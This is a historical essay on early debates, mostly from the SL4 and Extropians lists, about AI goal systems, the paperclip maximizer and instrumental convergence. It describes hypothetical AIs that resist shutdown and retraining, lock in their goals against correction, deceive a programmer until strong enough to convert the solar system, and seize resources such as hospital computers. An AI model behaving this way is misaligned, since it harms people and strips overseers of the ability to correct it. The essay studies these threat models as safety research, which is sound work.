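In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel also expected drift towards his preferred arrangement, which had abstract values at the top. He called this arrangement an "attractor", a state that a system moves towards from many starting points.

Ben Goertzel divided the values he wanted an AI to have into Easy and Hard ones. The Easy values, which programmers could define mathematically, included creating new patterns, knowing a diverse range of patterns and preserving old ones that had proved useful. The Hard values included life and the happiness of others, which a young AI would not know how to recognise. Goertzel's AI system, Novamente, had a PleasureNode, a rough equivalent of the brain's pleasure signals. The Easy values would raise the node's activity automatically. For the Hard values, human teachers would raise it when the AI was with happy people, until the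 AI learned to value their happiness.

Goertzel guessed that the Easy values, which had the least to do with people, were more likely to survive repeated self-modification, though he also called the question "anybody's guess". He recognised that an AI might reach superhuman intelligence without learning to tell whether a person was happy, and might devote itself to subjects such as mathematics or astronomical data. Such an AI could harm people without disliking them, since it would have no reason to take them into account.

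On 6 May, in *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, Yudkowsky (2002) answered only the point about abstraction. He thought Goertzel had confused category structure, which concerns what is a kind of what, with event structure, which concerns what leads to what. Taking a particular medicine can lead to good health, but medicine is not a kind of health. A goal can therefore stand above its subgoals without being more abstract than they are.

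He added that people's goals mostly involve categories at a middle level of abstraction, which psychologists call basic-level categories. "Chair" is one, between "furniture" and "deckchair". People can picture a chair in general but not a piece of furniture in general, and they sit on nearly all chairs in the same way. Yudkowsky thought that humans could often think about Friendliness easily at this level, and that an AI might come to do the same. Even if it did not, he saw "no great difficulty" in keeping an abstract supergoal stable. The AI would need to know how the abstract idea applied to concrete cases, and it would need feedback, which could be as simple as a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

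His distinction removes Goertzel's main reason for expecting the hierarchy to overturn itself, but it does not address the argument about accumulating errors. Like Goertzel's remedy, his depends on people, and the button helps only while the AI lets the programmer press it and takes the result into account.

### Survival, memory and intelligence

These debates only occasionally touched on survival, resources and intelligence as subgoals. The clearest dispute about survival took place on the Extropians list. On 17 February 2002 Yudkowsky quoted an argument by the subscriber John Clark that an AI able to improve itself could also destroy itself. Clark concluded that its makers must hardwire it "at the very lowest level" to feel that improving itself was good and destroying itself was bad. He also wrote that the AI's other goals would not matter unless it found its continued existence "intrinsically"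 more desirable than oblivion.

Yudkowsky replied the next day by asking why the sentence included the word "intrinsically". Clark was right that a self-modifying AI needs to avoid destroying itself, but survival could be a subgoal of almost any lasting purpose. Clark needed a further argument to show that the preference for survival must be built in. Yudkowsky complained, as he had in 2000, that people were not distinguishing supergoals from subgoals.

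Goertzel agreed in theory that an AI could do without a basic goal of self-preservation, since it could come to value itself for the good it did. But his team had found that their early prototypes needed a goal of keeping themselves healthy. A young system had to know at once that using up all its memory was bad, without having to work out that running out would eventually be bad for other living beings. Goertzel thought they might be able to remove the goal later.

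This is one of the few observations in the debate that came from a running program. It shows a practical weakness in Yudkowsky's scheme, because a subgoal protects an AI only once the AI can see why it needs that subgoal. The programmers could try telling the AI why, as Yudkowsky had proposed for curiosity, but a very simple program might not understand. Making health a basic goal would solve this problem but give the AI a reason to preserve itself even when this helped nobody.

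Goertzel worried that a program would waste the memory it had. These exchanges do not seem to include an argument that an AI would try to acquire more memory or other resources to achieve its goals. Participants discussed self-improvement more often, usually as a technical process. In an SL4 post of February 2002, Yudkowsky distinguished weak self-improvement, or ordinary learning, from strong self-improvement, which includes deliberately changing one's own source code. He discussed how fast such a process might go, and warned against assuming that it would be at least exponential early on or at most exponential later.

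In December 1998, someone on the Extropians list asked why an AI would consider intelligence important if nobody had programmed it to. Dan Clemmensen answered that the AI would know it used its intelligence to achieve its other goals, and that "increasing its intelligence is an obvious subgoal to just about any other goal". For this one subgoal, his claim is nearly as broad as the later convergence thesis, and it came two and a half years before the 2001 document.

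### Goals that cannot change

An AI may also have reason to protect its goals from change, and posters discussed this further in 2002. In January Wei Dai argued on the Extropians list that superintelligences would probably settle quickly into long-term goals that never changed. He wrote that people change because they die and are replaced, try attractive ideas that fail, or learn something surprising about the world, and he presumed that a superintelligence would not have these problems. Ken Clements (2002), in *Stablity of SIs*, quoted this on 17 January and objected that nobody had any way to make such predictions.

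A month later Zero Powers, who had started the Friendliness thread of 2000, argued on the same list that nobody could impose friendliness on a superior mind. Genes had made people want sex because it led to children, but people had invented contraception. He expected a superhuman AI to escape its designers' goals in the same way.

Yudkowsky replied on 19 February that people could resist evolution only because of other abilities that evolution had given them. Humans had evolved to argue about one another's motives, which had given them ways to adopt new moral views. Modern knowledge and technology had made these abilities much more powerful. An AI would not acquire these abilities simply by becoming more intelligent. He feared that without them its goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", including goals that people would regard as stupid or wrong.

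He set out the reasoning more fully in an SL4 exchange with Bill Hibbard, a researcher in Madison, Wisconsin, who had written a book on superintelligent machines. Hibbard wanted to train such machines by reinforcement, with human happiness as the reward and human unhappiness as the punishment. In a message that Hibbard quoted on 12 December 2002, Yudkowsky objected that a simple system of this kind would "almost instantly short out" once it could modify itself. Later that day Yudkowsky gave the argument in detail:

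1. Reinforcement changes what the AI wants in response to what happens to it.
2. The AI judges every plan by what it wants now, including plans to alter its own code.
3. If its wants change, it will act on the new ones, and the things it wants now will be less likely to happen.
4. It will therefore remove the reinforcement mechanism as soon as it can.

He said that such a system "flash-freezes itself". Suppose an AI has so far learned to seek praise, and its trainers plan to teach it later that people's welfare matters more. The AI would predict that the later lessons would make it seek less praise, so it would remove the part of itself that could learn them.

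The argument applies whatever the AI wants, so a machine that seeks praise and one that seeks chess victories would both have reason to protect their goals. Omohundro (2008) later included the same tendency among his basic AI drives. Yudkowsky used the argument to criticise one kind of design. He thought that people, and a properly designed Friendly AI, would avoid the freeze because they could regard their own goals as mistaken.

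The second step holds for an AI that judges outcomes in the world by its learned goals. An AI that wants the reward signal itself has a reason to keep the mechanism and tamper with it, as in the wireheading stories. The argument also requires that the AI can tell which parts of itself change its goals and which only teach it facts, because removing both would make it worse at getting what it wanted.

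On 13 December, Hibbard wrote that reinforcement learning was fundamental to how brains worked, and that any mind unable to predict the world perfectly would need it. He accepted that the AI would refuse changes that harmed its values, but saw this as an advantage because it would lock the machine into serving human happiness. He compared the AI to a mother, who would not alter her brain so that she stopped loving her children. He noted that Goertzel had raised the opposite objection, that an AI's values might drift.

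Goertzel's objection concerns changes that an AI makes by accident or fails to notice, while Yudkowsky's concerns changes that it can foresee and prevent, so both could apply to the same AI. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described this as the default course for a carelessly built AI. Its values might drift during its early, haphazard improvements, then become permanently fixed once it was clever enough to guarantee the effects of its changes.

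Yudkowsky also asked Hibbard what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what he really wanted. Hibbard answered that getting what he wanted made him happy. But Yudkowsky was also asking how the design would recover if its programmers had made a philosophical mistake, and Hibbard acknowledged that this was a major issue for any design. If an AI were locked into its values, its programmers would have to find the mistake before the AI could stop them from correcting it.

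## From mistaken subgoals to wrong supergoals, 2003–2005

Yudkowsky never thought that a capable AI was likely to let a subgoal defeat its supergoal. In March 2000 he told the Extropians list that even the simple planning programs of the time could avoid that mistake, so a superintelligence could not plausibly make it. In 2001 he was almost as dismissive of badly chosen supergoals, such as the one in the Riemann Hypothesis story. By 2004 he expected well-meaning researchers to give an AI the wrong supergoal without noticing, and he called avoiding this the hard part of the problem.

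### Hibbard's critique

In 2002, Bill Hibbard proposed training AIs with human happiness as the reward. On 9 May 2003, he criticised the Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI, and the 2001 document behind them, in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003). He posted the message to SL4 and to a second list for AI researchers, and put it on his website as *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*.

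Two of his four points concerned goals. The guidelines described an AI that learns and corrects its own supergoal, but they used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. Hibbard thought that a company or government could give these words whatever meaning suited it. He also argued that the 2001 definition of Friendliness required the AI to understand most people well enough to separate what all humans share from ordinary variation and individual personality, which only a superintelligence could do. Until it became one, the AI needed other values to guide its learning, and the document left those values to the programmers.

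Yudkowsky replied a few hours later and conceded much of this. He called the 2001 document "confessedly incomplete" and wrote that a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of

- things that physically exist in the outside world,
- the sensory information that reaches the AI, and
- computations that the AI knows how to perform.

He did not have such a description. In the meantime he thought a young AI should stay out of the real world, and that if it had to act, it should do what the programmer told it, perhaps with a right to refuse.

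Hibbard feared that powerful organisations would choose selfish values for AI, such as profit or military victory, and wanted governments to regulate the choice. Yudkowsky feared that people would get the definitions wrong, so that the AI did something nobody had intended. He wrote that anyone fighting over an AI's values was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He thought that if a company built a superintelligence to maximise profit, the people there would probably die before they could spend the money.

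Hibbard answered on 11 May that designers should control an AI's values but not its reasoning, except to make sure the reasoning was accurate. He said the first values should be simple measures of human happiness, which learning would make richer. He compared this to a baby, who at first loves its mother for touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and later connects these to a much fuller understanding of her.

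Durant Schoon, another participant, asked on 14 May why this enrichment would happen, and happen in the right way. A seed AI would eventually take over the programmers' job and choose the values of its own successors. Schoon therefore wanted it to understand why its values were good, so that it could work them out again if something corrupted them. Otherwise, he warned, a literal pursuit of happiness might end with microscopic "bliss-bots" altering everyone's brain chemistry.

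On 26 May Hibbard answered an objection that an AI trained on human happiness could never become more intelligent than humans. "Values and intelligence are independent," he replied. In a game such as noughts and crosses, a fixed procedure plays perfectly, so extra intelligence is useless. Most values have no such procedure, so an AI could use unlimited intelligence in serving them. He meant this as a defence of happiness as a goal, but the argument applies more widely than he seems to have intended, because an AI with a terrible goal could use unlimited intelligence too.

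### Happiness and mannequins

By the end of the month, they were arguing about defining the AI's values as happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, which experts in human behaviour would train the AI to recognise. On 29 May Yudkowsky replied that a pleasure drug would satisfy this definition, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins".

He added that the design would appear to work until the AI could replace people with mannequins and expected to win the fight. A weak AI can get happy faces only by pleasing the people around it, so its programmers see the behaviour they hoped for. When the AI becomes stronger, its goal stays the same, but it finds a better way to reach that goal, and humans are an obstacle.

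Yudkowsky had given Goertzel a fuller example of the same failure in an argument about AI morality. In it, a programmer believes that morality rests on rational self-interest and that AIs can improve only at a steady rate, so he builds a completely selfish AI.

1. While the AI depends on the programmer, he teaches it that cooperation pays. It cooperates for selfish reasons, as his theory predicts.
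2. As it becomes more intelligent, it realises that he is wrong on two points. Its intelligence is growing faster than he thinks, and turning humans into computing hardware would serve it better than trading with them.
3. It hides this. It gives him an attractive theory about the wealth that humans and AIs will create together.
4. It offers to design a much better antibiotic if he lets it experiment with making proteins.
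5. A year later, the whole solar system is computing hardware.

The AI in this story never confuses a subgoal with a supergoal. It cooperates, deceives the programmer and takes over the solar system because each of these serves the goal the programmer gave it. In 2001 Yudkowsky had taken comfort in the idea that researchers would see about a hundred innocent errors before a dangerous one. In this story they would see no innocent errors first, because the AI has a reason to behave well until it is too strong to stop. Yudkowsky did not explain why a selfish AI would want so much computing power, though his 2001 account of convergent subgoals provides the reason.

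Hibbard replied on 30 May that Yudkowsky was describing crude stimulus and response, not intelligence. He argued that an intelligent AI would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, food, freedom and worthwhile work, and would try to promote these over the long term. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

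An intelligent AI would learn these facts about people. But if its supergoal is happy faces, it learns them as ways to produce happy faces, and it may also learn that it can get more of them from mannequins. People's welfare is then only a subgoal, which the AI will drop when it finds a better method. The comparison with a baby works because a child comes to love its mother for herself, so learning changes what the child wants. Hibbard's plan therefore needed a subgoal to become a supergoal, in a way that happened to be good for people. The 2001 design was supposed to make such changes impossible, and according to Yudkowsky's argument of December 2002, an AI that foresaw one would prevent it.

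Hibbard also reasonably replied that Yudkowsky could use the same argument against any definition of value that referred to something an AI could observe, and that the institute's guidelines escaped it only because they contained no such definition. By the standard Yudkowsky set on 10 May, he would eventually need one. That standard did include things in the outside world as well as sensory information, so an AI might in principle care about people and not only about the images from its cameras. Neither man knew how to write such a goal. In June 2006 they were still arguing about whether the problem applied to reinforcement learning in general.

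### The first paperclips

The best-known example of a wrong supergoal is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. The older LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* says that Bostrom was the first to describe it, in 2003. The AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* says that Yudkowsky was the first to mention it, on the Extropians list. The dates give both claims some support.

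The earliest known mention of an AI devoted to making paperclips is in a message Yudkowsky sent to Extropians on 11 March 2003. He wrote that the hostile AIs he had in mind would be pure computational intelligence, devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. He mentioned the paperclips in passing, without explaining them. In the same thread he named AIXI-tl, a mathematical design for a reward-seeking agent by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, as a system that would be extremely effective and permanently hostile but have no feelings.

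Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and it was on his website by 5 August. Since authors usually submit conference papers months in advance, he may have written it before March. He cites Yudkowsky on other subjects but credits nobody for the paperclip example. Yudkowsky was sure that he had posted an earlier and fuller version, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. On the present evidence, Yudkowsky was the first to use the example in public and Bostrom was the first to explain it. The evidence doesn't show which of them thought of it first, or whether one heard it from the other.

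Bostrom and Yudkowsky also came to use the example differently. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom blames a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system. According to the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky later said he had meant an AI whose programmers try to give it some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans. His sentence of March 2003 fits either reading, so it does not confirm his later account.

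### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom wrote that the paperclip AI "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal" and would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

He supported the first with nearly the same argument that Yudkowsky had used on SL4 in December 2002 against Hibbard's design. An agent judges a change to its top goal by how well the change would serve its present goal, so making the change will generally be irrational. The argument applies to any top goal, including paperclips and friendliness.

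Bostrom presented goal preservation as good news, since an AI that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly, just as a true friend would not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. The argument may not apply to humans, who have competing drives and may have no top goal, so he recommended building superintelligences with one explicit top goal. Yudkowsky had meant the argument as a warning, because an AI built the way Bostrom recommended would also preserve any mistake the programmers made in its top goal.

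Bostrom also wrote that a superintelligence would be able to kill other agents, persuade them to change, or block their attempts to interfere. He did not argue in the paper that AIs with many different goals would want to do these things.

He presented the factories simply as a consequence of the goal. This step is easier to follow than in most of the examples, because the AI wants as many paperclips as possible and more material lets it make more.

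Bostrom had already given a more general reason in March 1999. Someone on the Extropians list doubted that a superintelligence, which the list called a Power, would care about anything as ordinary as its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied, "Why not?" He argued that if it was even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, everyone could die, unless people had been wise enough to make it ethical. This applies to any goal that more matter would help achieve, however little. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in 2001 to explain why an AI would convert the solar system for a tiny improvement in its chances of success.

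### Paperclips on SL4

In October 2003, Yudkowsky (2003) posted *HUMOR* to SL4, a joke "Critical Failure Table" for a role-playing game in which players roll three ten-sided dice to find out what their Friendly AI has done. In one result the AI grants every spoken request literally, in another it treats each person exactly as that person expects, and in a third it obeys any request that the United Nations General Assembly approves by majority vote. In most of the results, the AI competently pursues a version of Friendliness that is slightly or wildly wrong. None clearly shows a subgoal overriding its parent, and none has the AI converting the solar system into something else. A joke is weak evidence of what someone fears most, but the list suggests which mistakes came easily to his mind by then.

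By February 2004 Yudkowsky was using paperclips on SL4 as a familiar example. He argued that an AI could keep learning without changing what it wanted, because "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". Keith Henson, another subscriber, doubted this. He thought an AI that began to consider what paperclips were for might switch from metal to plastic, or to report covers, which do the job better. It might then reconsider whether to fasten papers together at all, and start making magnetic media.

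Yudkowsky asked why any of this would matter to a mind that only wanted paperclips. Henson had treated the paperclip as a subgoal, as it is for everyone who uses one. People want paperclips to hold papers together, and they will accept a substitute that does this better. The AI in the example would understand this purpose as well as Henson did, but it doesn't want paperclips for that purpose, so understanding it gives the AI no reason to stop making them.

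Henson also doubted that copies of an AI separated by millions of light years could act together, since they would have different information. In his example, two friendly AIs each try to move a galaxy out of the other's way, and both dodge to the same side. Yudkowsky suggested that each copy keep an identical stored "reference mind" and give it only the information that both copies have. The reference minds would then produce the same joint plan, and each copy could use its local knowledge to carry out its part. The method would work equally well for two AIs that wanted to fill both galaxies with paperclips.

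### *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

A few months later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided the work of creating a Friendly AI into three problems. The easiest was to keep a well-specified goal unchanged while the AI modifies itself. He thought this "relatively straightforward" in theory, although he and Goertzel had argued about it in 2002. Choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder. The hardest was to design a framework in which stating a goal would not automatically wipe out humanity.

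The hardest problem is technical. Even entirely kind programmers who agreed on what they wanted could fail by giving the machine a different goal from the one they intended. Yudkowsky wrote that without a solution, the designers' intentions would be "irrelevant to the outcome".

He still worried about goals that change. His list of easy ways to wipe out humanity included directed evolution, which does not hold a system to a fixed target, and tinkering with self-improving programs until something works. But it also included an AI that improves itself perfectly while preserving a goal its programmers have misunderstood. He thought faster computers would make all this easier for people who did not know what they were doing, and would not help anyone build a Friendly AI.

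He illustrated the hardest problem with two examples of one sentence each:

- An AI's goal is a "reward button", which people press when it pleases them. It may go on to fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers recording its total reward.
- Researchers train an AI to make humans smile. It may acquire a goal that it can satisfy by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

Yudkowsky stated these outcomes without arguing for them, and both depend on assumptions that he left out. The first AI must value the recorded total rather than the approval that the button was supposed to represent, and it must be able to change the record without anyone pressing the button. Even then, it needs the solar system only if the total can keep growing. A standard 64-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so an AI satisfied with the largest such number would need only 64 bits of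 memory to store it. An AI that always preferred a larger number would need ever more memory, since each extra bit roughly doubles the largest whole number it can store.

The smiling AI differs because its programmers never tell it to value smiley faces. It picks up this goal during training, when every smile it sees belongs to a person, so nothing it learns distinguishes happy people from the shape of a smile. For the example to work, the AI must also value more faces over fewer. If a tiny face weighed a billionth of a gram, the matter in a 70-kilogram person would make 70 trillion of them, and an AI that counted faces would have an overwhelming reason to use people as raw material. If it cared instead about the proportion of living people who were smiling, the tiny faces would be worthless to it. It might still do something horrible, such as fixing everyone's face in a smile, but it would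 have much less reason to turn the planets into faces.

The examples are therefore good evidence that a plausible goal can have a terrible result, but weaker evidence that most goals lead to the use of all matter. To reach the second conclusion, readers had to supply the general argument about atoms from 1999 or the one about convergent subgoals from 2001.

### What people would want

Yudkowsky's proposed solution begins with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him, since he wanted the box only to get the diamond.

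In Yudkowsky's 2001 terms, the diamond is Fred's supergoal and box A is a subgoal that rests on a false belief. An AI that took his request literally would be adopting his subgoal as its own supergoal. In 2001 Yudkowsky had told programmers never to give an AI one of their subgoals as a supergoal, and in the story of the boxes he extended that rule to anyone who makes a request. He used *volition* for what Fred would want if Fred knew where the diamond was.

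Yudkowsky proposed that the first Friendly AI should carry out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. He described this, in what he called poetic terms, as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we wished we were. The AI would predict what people would want under these conditions and act where their wishes strongly agreed. It would need much more agreement to push humanity towards a particular future than to prevent something that people would regret. Yudkowsky thought it safe to say that Fred would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even if Fred did not know what a paperclip or a solar system was.

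Yudkowsky said he was describing what he wanted the AI to do, which he compared to explaining why one wants to fly to London rather than how a Boeing 747 works. The proposal does not solve the hardest of his three problems, because a program meant to predict people's wishes may compute something else. He joked that he could give the same name to a process that replaced Fred with a potted plant and read its waving leaves.

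He did include a precaution for a young AI that found people's wishes too confused or unpredictable to extrapolate. Instead of guessing, it should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. A Friendly AI might accept this, since a wrong guess could harm the people it wanted to help. An AI that wanted ever-larger numbers or ever more smiley faces would have reason to avoid being switched off, so the precaution works only if the programmers have already got the goal approximately right.

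## Comparison with the convergence thesis of 2008 and 2012

Yudkowsky's reward-button and smiley-face examples of 2004 both begin with a goal that the designers got wrong. In March 2008, Steve Omohundro told a workshop on artificial general intelligence that even an apparently harmless goal could make a machine dangerous. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, a robot whose only goal was to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the published transcript, compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

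### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, argued that certain "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He described six:

1. AIs will want to improve themselves, and to understand themselves well enough to do it safely.
2. They will want to be rational, which means making their goals explicit and pursuing them consistently.
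3. They will try to keep those goals unchanged.
4. They will guard against counterfeit success, such as raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.
5. They will protect themselves.
6. They will want to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

A year earlier, Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, had given a shorter list: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

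His argument for the drive to be rational came from economics. An AI that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling round the three cities without ever being better off by its own standards. If each trip costs $100, it loses $300 on each circuit. Other agents could also exploit it by offering a series of bets that it would accept but that together were certain to lose it money. Competition removes only the inconsistencies that some rival is already exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI can search its own design for all of them. By the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann, an agent with no such weakness must act as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

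This is essentially the calculation that Yudkowsky set out in 2001, but he had recommended it to programmers as a standard for a machine they would build. Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine would arrive at it whatever its initial design, whether that used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He thought it hopeless to try to stop an AI from improving itself. If its designers blocked access to its code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build other agents to do the new computations. If Omohundro was right, the 2001 document's conclusions about subgoals apply to far more AIs than those built to Yudkowsky's plan.

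According to *AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis on LessWrong, the theorem shows that other agents can exploit an inconsistent AI, but does not directly imply that the AI will be driven to become consistent. Bostrom (2012) similarly argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

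In the talk, Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the drive to preserve goals. An AI might have a goal about its own stored goals, for instance that the number recording them should be zero, which it could best achieve by changing them. An AI short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expected to use. The third exception came from Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk. In a conflict, an AI might give itself a desire to punish anyone who harmed it, even to its own disadvantage, and let its enemies see this desire so that they believed the threat.

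This last case is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument that a Friendly AI would refuse to turn retaliation into an independent goal. He argued that the AI could work out when to retaliate almost as quickly as an instinct could, and with fewer mistakes. But an enemy who knows that the AI will reconsider may gamble that it will decide not to retaliate, so the instinct can be useful even if it is no faster.

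### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom stated the idea in its standard form. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate goals would increase an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Such goals are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The claim is more cautious than Omohundro's, partly because it takes account of an agent's situation as well as its goal. Bostrom described five such intermediate goals and gave reasons why an agent might not pursue each of them:

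| Intermediate goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working for its goal | Copies of the agent can do the work |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping the same final goals) | An agent that keeps its goal will keep serving it | The agent gains by letting others see its goal change, or its goal is about its own goals |
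| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better choices | The agent can get good advice more cheaply |
| Technological perfection | Better tools produce more from the same materials | Development costs more than it returns |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal | The agent cannot use them, or rivals already hold them |

He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that a person has to resist. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would call this a drive. His objection resembles Yudkowsky's insistence that a subgoal has no force of its own. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text from Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, describes the drives as "instrumental subgoals" but keeps the old name.

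Bostrom also weakened one of the exceptions in the 2001 document. Yudkowsky had written that an AI whose goal can be fulfilled once and for all has no reason to go on existing afterwards. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue if checking had no relevant drawback and it had nothing better to do. An AI may therefore still have a use for more resources after people would regard its goal as achieved. The exception would hold for an AI that stopped once it was sure enough, for example 99.9 per cent sure.

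Bostrom's strongest claim about resources concerned a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He argued that once it could build self-replicating spacecraft, it could colonise much of the universe by launching just one. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet might do this, because it could use distant matter to build better defences. He acknowledged that the reasoning becomes much less certain if the AI may have rivals of similar power.

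### What the earlier texts contained

The texts of 1998–2005 cover most of the same subgoals, but unevenly:

| Subgoal | Named? | Derived? | Claimed for all supergoals? | Treated as a danger? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-improvement | Yes, by Clemmensen (1998) and Yudkowsky (2001) | Yes, from Friendliness | Nearly: "just about any other goal" (Clemmensen) | Mainly if a change damages Friendliness |
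| Resources | Yes, by Yudkowsky (2001) | Yes, by Bostrom (1999) and Yudkowsky (2001) | For any goal that more matter would help | Yes |
| Self-protection | Yes, by Yudkowsky (2001) | Yes, as a means to the supergoal | No: an AI may want to shut down or may finish its task | Rarely, as in Minsky's Goldbach story (2000) |
| Goal preservation | Yes, by Yudkowsky (2002) | Yes, by Yudkowsky (2002) and Bostrom (2003) | Not explicitly by Yudkowsky, though his argument is general | Yes for Yudkowsky, but Bostrom saw it as an advantage |
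| Cooperation with others | Yes, in Yudkowsky's story of the selfish AI (2003) | Yes, for a selfish AI that still needs people | No | Yes, because the AI later turns on them |

The early writers came closest to the later thesis in what they wrote about resources. Bostrom's 1999 remark about atoms applies whatever the superintelligence wants. The argument for goal preservation was equally general, but neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom presented it alongside resources and self-improvement as something almost any AI would want.

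Cooperation is missing from both later lists. Its usefulness depends heavily on how strong the other agents are, so an AI may want allies at one stage but not at another.

### Convergence from the 2001 formula

Yudkowsky's formula for desirability already implies convergence, as a small example with invented numbers can show. Suppose there are three AIs. One wants to find a cure for potato blight, another wants to prove the Goldbach Conjecture, and the third wants to map the ocean floor. Each values success at 100 and failure at 0. Each has a 0.4 chance of success with its present computers and would have a 0.6 chance with more computing power. For each of them, the extra computing power is worth

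(0.6 − 0.4) × (100 − 0) = 20.

The answer is the same for all three because the formula uses only the value of success and the two probabilities. An observer who knew those numbers, but not the AIs' goals, could predict that each would give up anything worth less than 20 to get the extra power. An AI that considered each of the three goals equally likely to be the right one would also value the power at 20. This last case resembles Yudkowsky's interim-goal argument of 1999, in which a machine chooses a useful activity before it knows its purpose.

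The result fails for some supergoals. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible. Suppose a similar AI wants to keep its own electricity use under a limit for a year, and more computers would reduce its chance of doing so from 0.9 to 0.5. If staying under the limit is worth 100, the computers are worth (0.5 − 0.9) × 100, or −40, and the AI would refuse them even as a gift.

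The formula therefore gives the value of a means for one supergoal at a time. It cannot show how many supergoals would give computing power a positive value, which is what the convergence thesis is about. The claim that many would rests on the general usefulness of matter, energy and thinking, and on the difficulty of finding many goals that they would not help.

The danger appears if the three AIs can get the extra computing power only by taking computers from a hospital, which would harm patients. An AI that counted this harm as a loss of 50 would value taking the computers at 20 − 50, or −30, and would leave them alone. The three AIs place no value on the patients, so taking the computers is still worth 20 to them.

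### Selfishness and harmless goals

In the 2001 document, Yudkowsky used derived subgoals largely to argue that a well-built AI would not be selfish. Omohundro used much the same reasoning to argue that an AI with a harmless goal could cause great harm.

These conclusions are compatible. The chess robot protects itself because it cannot win games if it is destroyed. It does not value itself, and it might give up its resources if it expected another robot to win more games with them. The LessWrong Wiki describes a similar case in which two AIs have the same goal and the weaker one destroys itself to leave the stronger one in control. The robot's unselfishness would not make a person in its way any safer.

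Yudkowsky himself later put the point this way on If Anyone Builds It, the website for the 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence that he wrote with Nate Soares. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the site, answers readers who expect AIs without human instincts to be safe. According to the page, an AI still has to avoid destruction and secure resources to achieve its goals, even if it feels no greed or fear. Its actions can be deadly whatever its motive, just as a chess program can beat a person without feeling competitive.

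In 2001 Yudkowsky was often arguing with people who imagined an AI resenting its makers and wanting freedom, so it made sense for him to explain where human selfishness came from. This explanation was less useful to someone who thought the machine would be safe because it had no such feelings. The Riemann Hypothesis story, in the same document, was a warning to that reader. But Yudkowsky used it mainly to explain why programmers must not turn a means into an end, while Omohundro opened with the danger of innocent-looking goals.

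### Evidence of influence

Bostrom credited Omohundro with two "pioneering papers" on the subject. He cited works that Yudkowsky published in 2008 and 2011, but not the 2001 document or any mailing-list message. He took an illustration about alien monsters on magazine covers from the 2008 work, and cited the 2011 one when discussing the problem of giving an AI good goals. He also drew on a 1997 Extropy Online article by Alexander Chislenko to describe software agents that might exchange parts so freely that they no longer resembled separate persons.

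Bostrom had taken part in the earlier discussion, so the missing references do not show that he was unaware of it. Academic papers also seldom cite email lists. By 2003 he had published the argument for goal preservation, and his 2012 paper may therefore draw on his own earlier thinking as well as on Omohundro's. It does not support the idea that he took the thesis from *Creating Friendly AI*.

By 2007, Omohundro had direct contact with Yudkowsky's institute. On 9 September he spoke at its Singularity Summit in San Francisco, and the institute put the video online, according to the transcript of his talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007). The institute interviewed him the following month (Self-Aware Systems 2009). Goertzel, who argued against Yudkowsky in the 2002 debates on SL4, was one of three editors of the volume in which the 2008 paper appeared,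 according to Omohundro's page for *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In a ten-minute talk in March 2008, Omohundro thanked Shulman for suggesting additions but did not mention Yudkowsky, though such a short talk would not necessarily name everyone who influenced him.

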